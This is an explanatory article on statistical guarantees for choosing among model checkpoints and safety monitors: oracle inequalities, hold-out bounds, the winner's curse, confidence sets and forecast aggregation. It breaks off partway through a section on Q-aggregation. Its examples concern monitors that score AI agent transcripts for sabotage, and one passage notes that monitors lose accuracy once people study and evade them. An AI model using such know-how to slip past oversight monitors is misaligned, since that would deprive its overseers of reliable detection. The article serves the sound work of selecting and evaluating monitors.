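# Guarantees for selecting among learned models, checkpoints and monitors relative to the best candidate

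## What does a guarantee relative to the best candidate promise?

Model selection is the problem of using data to choose one of several models that could do the same job. It has long been studied in statistics and is common in machine learning, where a single training run can produce dozens of usable versions of a model. Under suitable assumptions, statisticians can prove that a simple selection method will choose a model that performs nearly as well as the best one on the list, even though nobody knows which one that is. These theorems are called *oracle inequalities*. They matter to developers of AI systems who must choose one version of a model, or one of several detectors of bad behaviour, after limited testing.

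Suppose a team has fine-tuned a language model to act as a coding agent and saved 20 *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at successive steps of training. The team also has three *monitors*, which are models that read a record of what the agent did, give it a suspicion score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The team will choose one checkpoint and one monitor to deploy. The *candidates* are the 20 checkpoints for the first choice and the three monitors for the second.

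Twenty candidates is an ordinary number. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics problems, with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. A team that picks blindly can therefore end up with a worse checkpoint, though part of that spread will be luck in the test items.

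### Risk and the oracle

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a candidate did on one case. For the coding agent, the loss is 1 if the agent fails a task and 0 if it succeeds. A candidate's *risk* is its expected loss on the cases it will encounter in use, so the coding agent's risk is its failure rate.

Nobody can observe the risk directly, so the team measures an average over a *hold-out set* of tasks not used in training. If checkpoint 14 fails 112 of 1,000 hold-out tasks, its score is 0.112, but its risk might be 0.105 or 0.12. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, treat such an average as a proxy for the risk. Much of learning theory is about the gap between the two.

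The *oracle* is the candidate with the lowest risk. Only someone who knew the full distribution of future tasks could identify it, so no procedure can be expected to pick it every time (Arlot and Celisse, 2009, *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*). The *excess risk* is the risk of whatever the team deploys minus the oracle's risk. If the oracle fails 10% of tasks and the team deploys a checkpoint that fails 11.5%, the excess risk is 0.015.

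If the runner-up is nearly as good as the oracle, selecting it adds little excess risk and can still satisfy a bound on that risk. Finding the true model is a different aim, which Arlot and Celisse call identification. They cite a 2005 proof by Yang that the two aims can conflict in regression, where no procedure can both be sure of finding the true model in the long run and achieve the best possible worst-case error rate.

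These guarantees apply only to the loss that the team measured. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning language-model agents, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the training data in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the best task score always came from the third pass or later. A selector with a perfect guarantee on validation loss would have missed that checkpoint in those 10 runs.

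### The constant and the remainder

An oracle inequality has this general form:

**risk of the outcome ≤ C × (risk of the oracle) + remainder**

The outcome is usually one chosen candidate, but it can also be a predictor that combines several. C is a constant of at least 1. The remainder depends on the number of candidates and the size of the hold-out set, and it determines how much fresh data the team needs.

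Suppose the best checkpoint fails 10% of tasks and the remainder is 0.02. The deployed checkpoint then fails at most 12% of tasks if C = 1, and at most 22% if C = 2. More data will shrink the remainder but not C, so the two bounds will fall toward 10% and 20%. Having C = 2 is a serious weakness when even the best candidate is mediocre, but it matters less when the best candidate is good. If the best checkpoint fails only 1% of tasks, doubling its risk adds one percentage point.

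Theorists accept a larger C because it can make the remainder much smaller. Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, call an inequality exact when C = 1 and nonexact when C is larger. They compare the two for squared loss with bounded outcomes, where the procedure picks whichever of M fixed candidates has the lowest average loss on n data points. For a fixed C above 1, the remainder is of order (log M)/n. With C = 1, for some sets of candidates the remainder cannot be of smaller order than √((log M)/n).

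With 20 candidates, 1,000 data points, and the constants in front of these terms set to one for illustration, the remainders are about 0.003 and 0.055. The bound with C = 2 is then tighter when the oracle's risk is below roughly 0.052. Both bounds hold for the same procedure, since C is part of the theorem and not a setting the team chooses.

C can mean different things in different papers. Some papers apply it to the whole risk, as above. Others first subtract the risk of the best conceivable predictor, including predictors not on the list, and often call the remainder "excess risk". *General oracle inequalities for model selection* (Mitchell and van de Geer, 2009) takes the second approach.

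Doubling only the avoidable part of the risk can give a much lower bound than doubling all of it. If 8% of the coding tasks have broken tests that no agent could pass, an oracle that fails 10% has only 2 points of avoidable failure. Doubling those 2 points gives a bound of 12% plus the remainder, while doubling the whole risk gives 20%. A hold-out lemma in *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) applies C = 2 only to the avoidable part. It doubles the candidate's squared distance from the true function but not the noise in the observations.

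### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

Most of these guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. The probability refers to the random draw of the hold-out set. The team tested on one set of 1,000 tasks out of the many it could have drawn, and a few of those sets are unrepresentative enough to make a poor checkpoint look good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a closely related guarantee can fail only when the user draws a bad calibration set, which happens with probability at most δ.

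δ = 0.05 limits the probability that the guarantee fails, not the share of tasks the agent fails or the share of the 20 checkpoints the bound misses. Once the team has its hold-out set and has chosen a checkpoint, the bound either holds for that checkpoint or it does not, and the team cannot tell which. If the guarantees for the checkpoint and the monitor each fail with probability at most 0.05, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 0.10, so both hold with probability at least 0.90.

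Other theorems bound the risk only in expectation, meaning on average over possible hold-out sets. Such a bound is less reassuring to a team that will choose only once, because an average excess risk of 0.01 could mean no excess on 19 out of 20 hold-out sets and an excess of 0.20 on the other.

### Close to the best, or below a limit

Suppose the training run went badly and all 20 checkpoints fail between 60% and 64% of tasks. A relative guarantee with C = 1 and a remainder of 0.02 still ensures that the deployed checkpoint fails at most 62% of tasks, but this is useless because nobody should deploy any of these checkpoints. Similarly, if the best of the three monitors misses 70% of harmful actions, a monitor within two points of it can miss up to 72%. The team would see the problem in the hold-out scores but not in the oracle inequality, which only bounds how much worse the chosen candidate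 is than the best one.

An *absolute* guarantee bounds the risk by a limit fixed in advance. In the standard form, given in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the user picks a tolerance α and an error level δ, and any setting the procedure returns must have risk at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. If the procedure cannot certify any setting, it returns none. With a limit of 10%, the team with the failed training run would almost always get no model, which is the right result. For a monitor, the limit might apply to the share of harmful actions it misses.

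An absolute guarantee, by contrast, can allow a candidate much worse than the best one. If the best candidate fails 2% of tasks, a checkpoint that fails 9% still satisfies a 10% limit, despite being 7 points worse. A team can ask for both an absolute limit and closeness to the best candidate. The procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues can certify a set of settings together, and the user may then pick any of them, even by looking at the same data again. It is therefore sensible to certify first and then choose the certified setting with the best score.

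### Where the assumptions can break

The simplest oracle inequalities assume that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). Data points are independent when none carries information about another, and identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht give the example of a pollster who repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random, each time from the entire electorate.

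*Stationarity* is a related property of data that arrive in time order. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) defines a sequence as stationary when any stretch of consecutive observations has the same joint distribution wherever in time it starts. Neither stationarity nor independence implies the other. For example, tasks in a stationary sequence can be dependent, with today's tasks resembling yesterday's even though the long-run mix never changes. Tasks that arrive independently are not stationary if the mix shifts from web development in spring to data analysis in autumn.

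These assumptions can fail in four separate places, and a repair for one of them does not carry over to the rest.

Data points can depend on each other. One of the hold-out sets that Chang and colleagues used had 305 grade-school mathematics examples, but some were variants of the same question, and there were only 244 original questions. A checkpoint that fails on one variant will probably fail on the others, so the set provides less evidence than 305 independent examples would. The problem would be worse for the coding team if its 1,000 tasks came from 50 software projects with 20 similar tasks each.

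The candidates can come to depend on the evaluation data, most obviously through leakage, where hold-out tasks end up in the training data. Chang and colleagues guarded against leakage by assigning whole groups of related questions to either the training set or the hold-out set before fine-tuning. Dependence is less visible when developers look at a hold-out score, change the model and test again on the same tasks. A post on Google's *Policy by the Numbers* blog explains that this makes the model depend on the hold-out data, even if it never trained on any of it. Scores can then keep improving without any reduction in the risk.

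The hold-out set represents tasks from the period when the team collected it. If users ask for different things next year, a change called *drift*, the scores estimate a risk that no longer applies, and the oracle may be a different checkpoint. Extra data from the old period make the estimate of the old risk more precise but don't correct for drift.

Deploying a model sometimes changes the data, unlike drift that would have happened whichever candidate the team deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this effect, gives the example of customers who alter their finances to game an automated credit score until the score stops working.

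Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the effect with a *distribution map*, a function that assigns to each model the data distribution that would arise after its deployment. Hold-out data come from the distribution that arose under an earlier model or no model, but the team will face its chosen model's risk on the distribution that arises once that model is deployed.

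Suppose monitor A misses 10% of harmful actions in the old records and monitor B misses 15%. People who want to misuse the agent then study whichever monitor is running. A is easy to evade and would miss 40% once deployed, while B would miss 20%. B is therefore the better monitor to deploy, even though A is the best candidate on the old records. A larger hold-out set of old records would only make the team more confident in A. Deploying A would not reveal the mistake either, because data collected under one model do not generally show how another would have performed.

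### Regret, for choices made again and again

So far the team has chosen once, but it could also reconsider every morning which monitor to run. If conditions keep changing, the data may have no fixed distribution, and then risk is undefined. Theorists of *online learning*, the study of decisions made in sequence as data arrive, use *regret* instead. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines regret as the total loss of the decisions made minus the total loss of a *comparator*, an alternative that the decision-maker could have followed over the same rounds. The usual comparator is the best fixed candidate in hindsight.

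Suppose a team counts a loss of 1 for each day a monitor makes an error, over 100 days. Monitor A errs on 10 of the first 50 days and 30 of the last 50. Monitor B errs on 30 of the first 50 and 6 of the last 50. Monitor C errs on 55 days overall. The team switches between them and makes 28 errors. The best fixed monitor is B, with 36 errors, so the team's regret is 28 − 36 = −8, meaning it made 8 fewer errors than it would have by using B alone.

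The same record looks mediocre against a stronger comparator. Running A for 50 days and then B would have produced 16 errors, 12 fewer than the team's 28. The most demanding comparison is with the best monitor on each day. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) formally defines this *dynamic regret*, which is never smaller than ordinary regret. If all three monitors erred together on exactly 7 days, the team's dynamic regret is 28 − 7 = 21.

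A regret bound is hard to interpret unless the reader knows its comparator, the candidate it measures against. An oracle inequality uses the candidate with the lowest risk under a distribution, even if another candidate did better in the sample. Ordinary regret uses the candidate with the lowest total loss on the sequence that occurred. An absolute guarantee bounds the loss or risk by a number, without comparing it to another candidate's.

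Theorists usually aim for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it may be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee is still relative to the best monitor, so it is worth little if every monitor is poor.

The tally also depends on the assumption that B would have made the same 36 errors had it been running all along. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that this rests on the classical model, in which an action affects only the current round's payoff. That assumption fails when people adapt to the monitor in use. The relevant quantity is then *policy regret*, which compares the team's errors with those B would have made had it run from the first day.

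## How much fresh evaluation data does it take to pick a near-best candidate?

A team that chooses only once can often finish training all its checkpoints before collecting a new hold-out set. It then scores every checkpoint on that set and keeps the one with the lowest error. If the items are i.i.d. draws from the distribution the model will be used on, a short proof bounds the excess risk of that choice. With 20 checkpoints, the basic version of the proof requires about 33,000 items to guarantee an excess risk of at most 2 percentage points with 95% probability. Far fewer items are enough if the checkpoints mostly fail on the same ones.

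### The bound in three steps

Start with a single checkpoint, fixed before anyone collects the hold-out items. Its hold-out error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and the expected value of that average is the checkpoint's risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average lands far from its expected value. For any margin w,

**P(|hold-out error − risk| ≥ w) ≤ 2·exp(−2nw²)**

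With 1,000 items and a margin of 5 points, the right-hand side is about 0.013. The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it also covers tasks with partial credit.

The second step extends this to all the candidates at once. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, the probability that any hold-out error is off by w or more is therefore at most 2M·exp(−2nw²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for w gives

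**w = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))**

For 20 candidates, 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin w is 5.8 points. It would be 4.3 points for a single checkpoint fixed in advance, so covering 19 more adds only 1.5 points.

Now suppose that every hold-out error is within w of the corresponding risk. The winner's risk is at most its hold-out error plus w. Its hold-out error is no higher than the oracle's, because the team picked the lowest. The oracle's hold-out error is in turn at most its risk plus w. Putting these together,

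**risk of the winner ≤ risk of the oracle + 2·√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))**

The lecture notes *Model Selection* (Zhang, 2019) give the bound in this form, as an exact oracle inequality with C = 1.

With δ = 0.05, 20 candidates and 1,000 items, the bound is 11.6 points. Increasing the number of candidates, M, to 2,000 raises the bound only to 15.0 points, because it depends on M through a logarithm. With 20 candidates and 10,000 items, the bound falls to 3.7 points. Halving the bound always takes four times as many items.

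The logarithmic dependence on the number of candidates stops helping if that number grows exponentially with the number of items, n. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even date. There are 2n students, the data cover at most half of them, and the candidates are all 2²ⁿ possible rules. One of those rules fits every observed student perfectly but is no better than chance on the rest, so its expected error is at least 25%. The bound for this case is above 100% however large n is.

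An 11.6-point bound is weak for ordinary checkpoints. In the median fine-tuning run that Chang and colleagues studied, only 3.5 points separated the best checkpoint's score from the worst, so a team could probably have picked the worst checkpoint and still stayed within the bound. Reducing the bound to 1 point would require about 134,000 items, which few teams have for tasks that take an agent minutes or hours to attempt.

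### Which independence the proof needs

Hoeffding's inequality requires the items to be independent. One solution to Seldin's exercise on what happens without independence is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result n times. Each copy has an expected value of 0.5, but the average is always 0 or 1, so it is off by 0.5 no matter how large n is.

If the 1,000 coding tasks come from 50 software projects, 20 from each, and only the projects are independent draws, the safe approach is to treat each project's average failure rate as one item. Then n is 50, and the bound for 20 candidates is 52 points. Tasks within a project usually differ enough to provide more information than a single item would, but this bound doesn't reflect that.

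Hoeffding's inequality also requires the candidates to be independent of the items, so it does not cover a checkpoint trained on hold-out tasks or one the team built after studying earlier scores on those tasks.

The candidates do not have to be independent. The union bound holds however much the events overlap, so the 20 checkpoints can come from one training run and fail on the same tasks. The bound is then looser than necessary. If all 20 were identical, there would be only one chance of an unlucky score, but the formula would still count 20.

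### Comparing candidates on the same items

A paired comparison uses that overlap by subtracting the oracle's loss from the candidate's on each item. The difference is 1 if only the candidate fails, −1 if only the oracle fails, and 0 if both fail or both succeed. Its expected value is the candidate's excess risk.

If each candidate's outcome differs from the oracle's on at most 4% of items, the variance of the difference is at most 0.04. By comparison, two checkpoints that each failed 10% of tasks independently would differ on 18% of them.

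Hoeffding's inequality cannot exploit this, because it depends on the range of the losses and not on their variance. *Bernstein's inequality* does use the variance. Write v for the variance limit and L for ln(2M/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's average difference on the hold-out set falls below its expected value by more than

**√(2vL/n) + 4L/(3n)**

The winner's hold-out error is no higher than the oracle's, so its average difference is zero or negative and its excess risk is at most the sum of the two terms. For 20 candidates and 1,000 items, the terms are 2.3 and 0.9 points, or 3.2 in total.

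| Hold-out items | Basic bound (points) | Paired bound, outcomes differing on at most 4% of items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The improvement at 1,000 items is smaller than it looks, because a candidate whose outcome differs from the oracle's on at most 4% of items cannot have an excess risk above 4 points, even if the team chooses at random. The hold-out set lowers that limit only to 3.2 points. At 10,000 items the bound is 0.8 points, so most of the guarantee comes from the data.

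In practice, nobody knows which candidate is the oracle, so the team can measure how often each pair of candidates differs and allow for error in the largest of these rates. Alternatively, it can use an *empirical* Bernstein inequality, which Seldin's textbook also covers. This inequality replaces the unknown variance with an estimate from the sample, which makes the bound somewhat larger.

### Choosing a training recipe by cross-validation

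A hold-out set takes data away from training. *Cross-validation* reduces this loss by splitting the data into several parts, called folds. The team trains on all but one fold, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each fold and averages the results. This compares training recipes, such as different learning rates, and each recipe produces a new model for every fold. The method is little help in choosing among checkpoints of one expensive run, since the team would have to repeat the run for each fold.

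van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, proved an oracle inequality for this procedure. For i.i.d. data and any η > 0,

**expected risk of the selected recipe ≤ (1 + 2η) × expected risk of the oracle recipe + remainder**

For bounded losses such as the 0-1 loss, the remainder is of order log(1 + M)/n₁, where n₁ is the number of items in the test fold. Setting η to zero makes the constant 1, but the remainder then shrinks only as 1/√n₁. The guarantee holds only in expectation.

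The theorem's rate is more useful than its numerical values. With 0-1 loss and η = 0.5, which makes the constant 2, the remainder for 20 recipes is about 40 percentage points with 1,000 test items and 4 points with 10,000. The proof also doesn't exploit averaging over folds, so 1,000 examples in ten folds count as n₁ = 100, even though every example is tested once.

Both sides of the inequality refer to models trained on part of the data. If a team has 10,000 examples and uses five folds, the theorem applies to recipes trained on 8,000 examples. Most teams then retrain the winning recipe on all 10,000, and the theorem does not bound the risk of that final model. The winner at 8,000 will often still be the best at 10,000, but a recipe that needs more data could do better.

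*Aggregated Hold-Out* (Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle, 2019) studies a way to avoid retraining. The procedure picks the model with the lowest error on the test part of each split, then averages the chosen models' predictions. When the risk is convex, as with squared loss, the averaged predictor is at least as good as one chosen using a single split. For 0-1 loss, a majority vote replaces the average and the guarantee has an extra constant factor.

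For classification, van der Vaart and colleagues also showed when the fast rate is available without doubling the whole risk. They count only the avoidable risk, and they assume that a classifier which often disagrees with the best conceivable one also has noticeably more risk. As in the paired comparison, good candidates disagree with the best classifier so rarely that the comparison has little noise, while candidates that disagree often are bad enough to stand out. The remainder is of order log(1 + M)/n₁ in the most favourable case, where no input's label is close to a coin flip, and returns to order 1/√n₁ in the least favourable.

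In *Distribution-Free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-Validation Risk Estimation*, Marcondes and Peixoto (2023) wrote that cross-validation is poorly understood in theory for such a widely used method. They proved bounds that hold for any data distribution, but conceded that such bounds may be too pessimistic for practical use.

### Why the winner's own score is too good

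Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a risk of exactly 10%, so any choice has zero excess risk. On 1,000 items, their hold-out error rates will still vary around 10% with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If these errors are independent across checkpoints, the lowest of the 20 will be about 1.8 points below the true risk on average. The team will then report an error of about 8.2% for a model that fails 10% of the time.

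This is the *winner's curse*. Seldin compares it to asking a group of archers to shoot once each and sending the one with the best shot to a competition. A single shot by an archer chosen in advance is a fair sample of their ability, but the best shot in the group is partly luck. Similarly, the hold-out error of a checkpoint fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of its risk, but the lowest hold-out error on a list tends to underestimate the risk of the checkpoint it belongs to.

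The bias depends on how much the candidates really differ. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the best-measured candidate's gain on a fresh selection set overstates its true gain by (1 − h²)·σ·κ on average. Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the best score is expected to be. For 20 candidates with normally distributed scores, κ is about 1.87. If the checkpoints' true risks varied as much as the noise, h² would be 0.5 and the overstatement would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.3.

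Accepting a change only when it appears to help can make this worse. Suppose an update truly lowers performance by 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The same paper's calculation shows that when such an update passes, its score is too high by 1.53 points on average, so it appears to improve performance by about half a point.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the winner's curse on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result down to the noise level of the full set. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and they estimated that this top score was overstated by 0.90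 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.90 points.

The estimated bias in the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners again on the other half. The correction reduced the average gap between the two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. It can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

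A simpler remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint on a second fresh set. The new score is unbiased because the checkpoint was chosen before that set was used. If the team cannot get a second set, the union bound still gives a valid margin of error, since the 5.8 points calculated earlier apply to all 20 hold-out errors at once, including the chosen checkpoint's.

The bias is protective when a team tests an update against the checkpoint it already chose, because the old checkpoint's inflated score makes the update harder to approve. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) builds a paired test on this idea. The test counts the items that the update repairs and those that it breaks, and ignores the rest. If the update is no better, each of these changes has at most a 50% chance of being a repair. The probability of at least 15 repairs in 20 changes would then be at most about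 0.02, so an update with 15 repairs and 5 breaks passes at the 5% level, while one with 14 repairs and 6 breaks does not.

Chen and Li proved that this test approves a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, even when it includes the items used to select the old checkpoint and however correlated the candidates are. The proof requires the team to fix the recipe for the update without looking at those items. Because the old checkpoint's answers are already on file, 256 new evaluations give 256 pairs instead of 128. Their two prospective experiments did not establish that the test is more accurate than a fresh test with the same budget.

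### Returning a set instead of a winner

When several candidates have nearly the same score, reporting only the winner doesn't show how little the data can distinguish them. A *confidence set* is a list of candidates that contains the best one with a stated probability, and the basic bound provides one. If all 20 hold-out errors are within 5.8 points of the risks, the oracle's hold-out error is at most 11.6 points above the winner's. The team can therefore keep every checkpoint whose hold-out error is within 11.6 points of the winner's, and this set will include the oracle with probability at least 95%. In a run with a 3.5-point spread, the team would keep all 20.

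Kim and Ramdas (2025) developed a sharper method in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*. It splits the hold-out set in half. For each candidate, it uses one half to identify the strongest rival, which in the simplest version is the other candidate with the lowest error. It then uses the other half to test whether the candidate is significantly worse than that rival on the same items. The method returns the set of candidates that the test does not reject.

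Suppose each half has 500 tasks. On the second half, checkpoint 3 fails 30 tasks that its rival passes, and passes 10 that its rival fails. Its failure rate is therefore 4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1.25 points, so the test rejects it. Checkpoint 9 fails 15 tasks that its rival passes, and passes 10 that its rival fails. Its failure rate is only 1 point higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, so it stays.

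The method needs no union-bound correction for the number of candidates, because it compares each candidate with only one rival, chosen without using the testing half of the data. The guarantee holds for any number of candidates, even if they are strongly correlated. It is asymptotic, so the 95% level is exact only in the limit of large samples, whereas the Hoeffding set is valid at any sample size.

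Ties complicate the meaning of "contains the best". If checkpoints 7 and 12 are equally good, a set could have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, a 95% chance of including each one separately, or a 95% chance of including both at once. Kim and Ramdas's main method provides the second guarantee, and they describe a modification for the third. An older procedure, the model confidence set of Hansen and colleagues, is also designed for the third, but Kim and Ramdas found that it was very slow and tended to return large sets.

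A confidence set may also contain poor candidates that the data could not rule out, so the member that is cheapest to run may not be nearly as good as the best. Under the basic bound, a checkpoint from the 11.6-point set could have an excess risk of up to 23 points. For any tolerance ε, *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) constructs an inner set that contains only models whose risk is within ε of the best, and an outer set that contains all such models. Both properties hold simultaneously for every ε at the chosen confidence level. A team that wants a cheap model can therefore safely take one from the inner set, if it is not empty. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) also argues for finding all nearly optimal models when tuning, and builds confidence sets from cross-validated scores.

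Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, applied the idea to whole families of models. Their procedure looks for every family whose best model is as good as the best in any family. Before ruling out a simple, interpretable kind of model, a developer could use the procedure to check whether it can match a complex one. The practical version fits one model from each family on part of the data and compares the fitted models on the rest, using a single split or cross-validation.

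In a comparison of linear models with random forests, which average many decision trees, the test ruled out the linear family on some real datasets but not on others, with no obvious link to dataset size. Adding noise to the data made the linear models much harder to rule out. The test can therefore fail to rule out a simple family either because the family is competitive or because the data are too noisy to show that it isn't.

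The fitting step adds another risk, because the model fitted from a family may be far worse than the best one in that family, and the tests may then wrongly exclude the family. Cecil and Mentch ran the tests at a 10% error level in simulations with 200 observations and 63 families of random forests, each using a different set of input variables. When the signal was weak, the tests wrongly excluded the family with the right variables more than 10% of the time. This problem does not arise with a fixed list of trained checkpoints or monitors, because the tests compare the candidates themselves.

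## When is combining candidates safer than choosing one?

In the basic bound, the excess risk of the hold-out winner shrinks only as 1/√n. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008) proved in *Learning by Mirror Averaging* that no *selector*, meaning a procedure that returns exactly one of the M candidates, can improve on that rate in the worst case under squared loss. For each selector, there is a problem on which its expected excess risk is at least a constant times √((log M)/n). They also built an *aggregate*, a weighted combination of the candidates, whose expected excess risk is at most a constant times (log M)/n.

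Averaging candidates helps when they make numerical forecasts scored by squared loss. It does not help in general with yes-or-no decisions, and generated text or code has to be combined in a different way.

### Two monitors that the data cannot separate

Squared loss is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome. Suppose two monitors forecast whether a transcript contains sabotage, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and they disagree on every transcript. Monitor A is right 50.5% of the time and monitor B 49.5%, so their risks (expected squared losses) are 0.495 and 0.505.

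On 10,000 labelled transcripts, the share that A gets right has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, which is as large as its lead over 50%. B therefore scores higher on the hold-out set about 16% of the time, and the team's risk is then 0.01 higher than if it had chosen A. More transcripts would separate this pair, but for any n there is a closer pair that is just as hard to separate, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The log M appears because a longer list has more inferior candidates that could score best by chance.

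Averaging the two monitors gives a forecast of 0.5 on every transcript, with a squared loss of 0.25 each time. That is about half of A's risk, and the team didn't have to find out which monitor was better. Averaging helps because squared loss is convex, so one error of 1 adds twice as much loss as two errors of 0.5 combined.

Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, express the gain as an identity:

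**risk of the averaged forecast = average risk of the candidates − variance of their forecasts**

The variance is the spread of the candidates' forecasts on the same item, averaged over items. Here it is 0.25, and subtracting it from the average risk of 0.5 leaves 0.25.

A rough calculation shows why this also works for monitors that disagree less. Let d² be the mean squared difference between two monitors' forecasts. An equal mix has a risk d²/4 below the average of their two risks. If forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference between their hold-out losses is at most 2d/√n. When the true gap is no larger than that, the mix's excess risk over the better monitor is at most d/√n − d²/4, which never exceeds 1/n. A wrong choice adds little risk when the forecasts are close, as in the paired comparison, and when they are far apart, the gain from averaging offsets the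 uncertainty about which monitor is better.

### Why yes-or-no decisions are different

A monitor that must either raise an alarm or stay silent has 0-1 loss, so each verdict is either right or wrong. When A and B disagree, any combined verdict matches one of them. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an error rate of 50% on those cases, midway between their own error rates.

Lecué's *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* shows that, on a scale of losses, combining candidates improves the worst-case rate only when the loss is curved. The scale runs from 0-1 loss through the *hinge loss*, which rises in a straight line as a classifier's score moves toward the wrong answer, to curved losses. From 0-1 loss up to and including the hinge loss, the best possible worst-case rate is √((log M)/n), and picking the candidate with the lowest hold-out loss achieves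 it. For any curved loss beyond the hinge loss, the best rate is (log M)/n, and selectors don't achieve it.

The hinge loss is the borderline case because it is linear for scores between −1 and 1, as *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* points out. The risk of a weighted average of classifiers is therefore the same weighted average of their risks, which cannot be lower than the lowest individual risk.

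Voting can still help on particular problems. If three classifiers each err independently on 10% of items, their majority vote errs on 2.8%. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

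Majority voting can do worse than choosing the best model when models make the same mistakes. On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

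The selection methods of the previous section are also the right ones for the coding team's checkpoints, because a patch either passes its tests or fails them, and two patches can't be averaged. Averaging is more useful for monitors' probability scores, before an alarm threshold is applied.

### The star estimator

One way to combine forecasts is to choose, from all possible weights, those that give the lowest hold-out loss. With many candidates, this choice is so flexible that it fits the noise in the hold-out set. Lecué and Rigollet explain in *Optimal Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2014) that the method is therefore suboptimal, even though it makes full use of averaging.

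Jean-Yves Audibert's *star estimator* searches a much smaller set of combinations:

1. Score every candidate on the hold-out set and find the winner.
2. For each other candidate, consider every mix of that candidate with the winner, from 0% to 100%.
3. Return the mix with the lowest hold-out loss.

The name comes from the shape of this set, in which line segments radiate from the winner to the other candidates. Gaïffas and Lecué (2018), in *Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation*, give a formula for the best mix on each segment. If the winner's hold-out loss is G, the other candidate's is F, and the mean squared difference between their forecasts is D, the weight on the other candidate is

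**λ = ½ × (1 − (F − G)/D)**, or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the winner has a loss of 0.200, another monitor has a loss of 0.204, and D is 0.02. The second monitor then gets a weight of 0.4, and the mix has a hold-out loss of 0.1968, lower than that of either monitor alone. If D were 0.004 or less, the second monitor would get zero weight, because it would differ too little from the winner to offset its higher loss.

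Gaïffas and Lecué proved a guarantee for a version that splits the data. The first half eliminates candidates that are clearly worse than the winner, and the second half determines the mix. When outcomes and forecasts are bounded, the mix has excess risk of order (log M)/n with high probability. No selector can achieve this rate in the worst case, so two is the smallest number of candidates that an optimal aggregate can use. Running two monitors on each transcript instead of 20 lowers the team's running costs.

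The star estimator's guarantee holds with high probability, which is an improvement on earlier methods. The aggregate of Juditsky and colleagues weights candidates by an exponential function of their past losses, and its guarantee holds in expectation. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) describes exponential weights as suboptimal in deviation, meaning that the excess risk can rise too far above its average. The star estimator avoids this problem. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), it also adapts to the range of the losses and the confidence level without needing either as an input.

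### Q-aggregation

*Q-aggregation* allows any set of weights but penalises combinations that rely too heavily on averaging. In its simplest form it chooses the weights that minimise

**½ × (hold-out loss of the combined forecast) + ½ × (weighted average of the candidates' own hold-out losses)**

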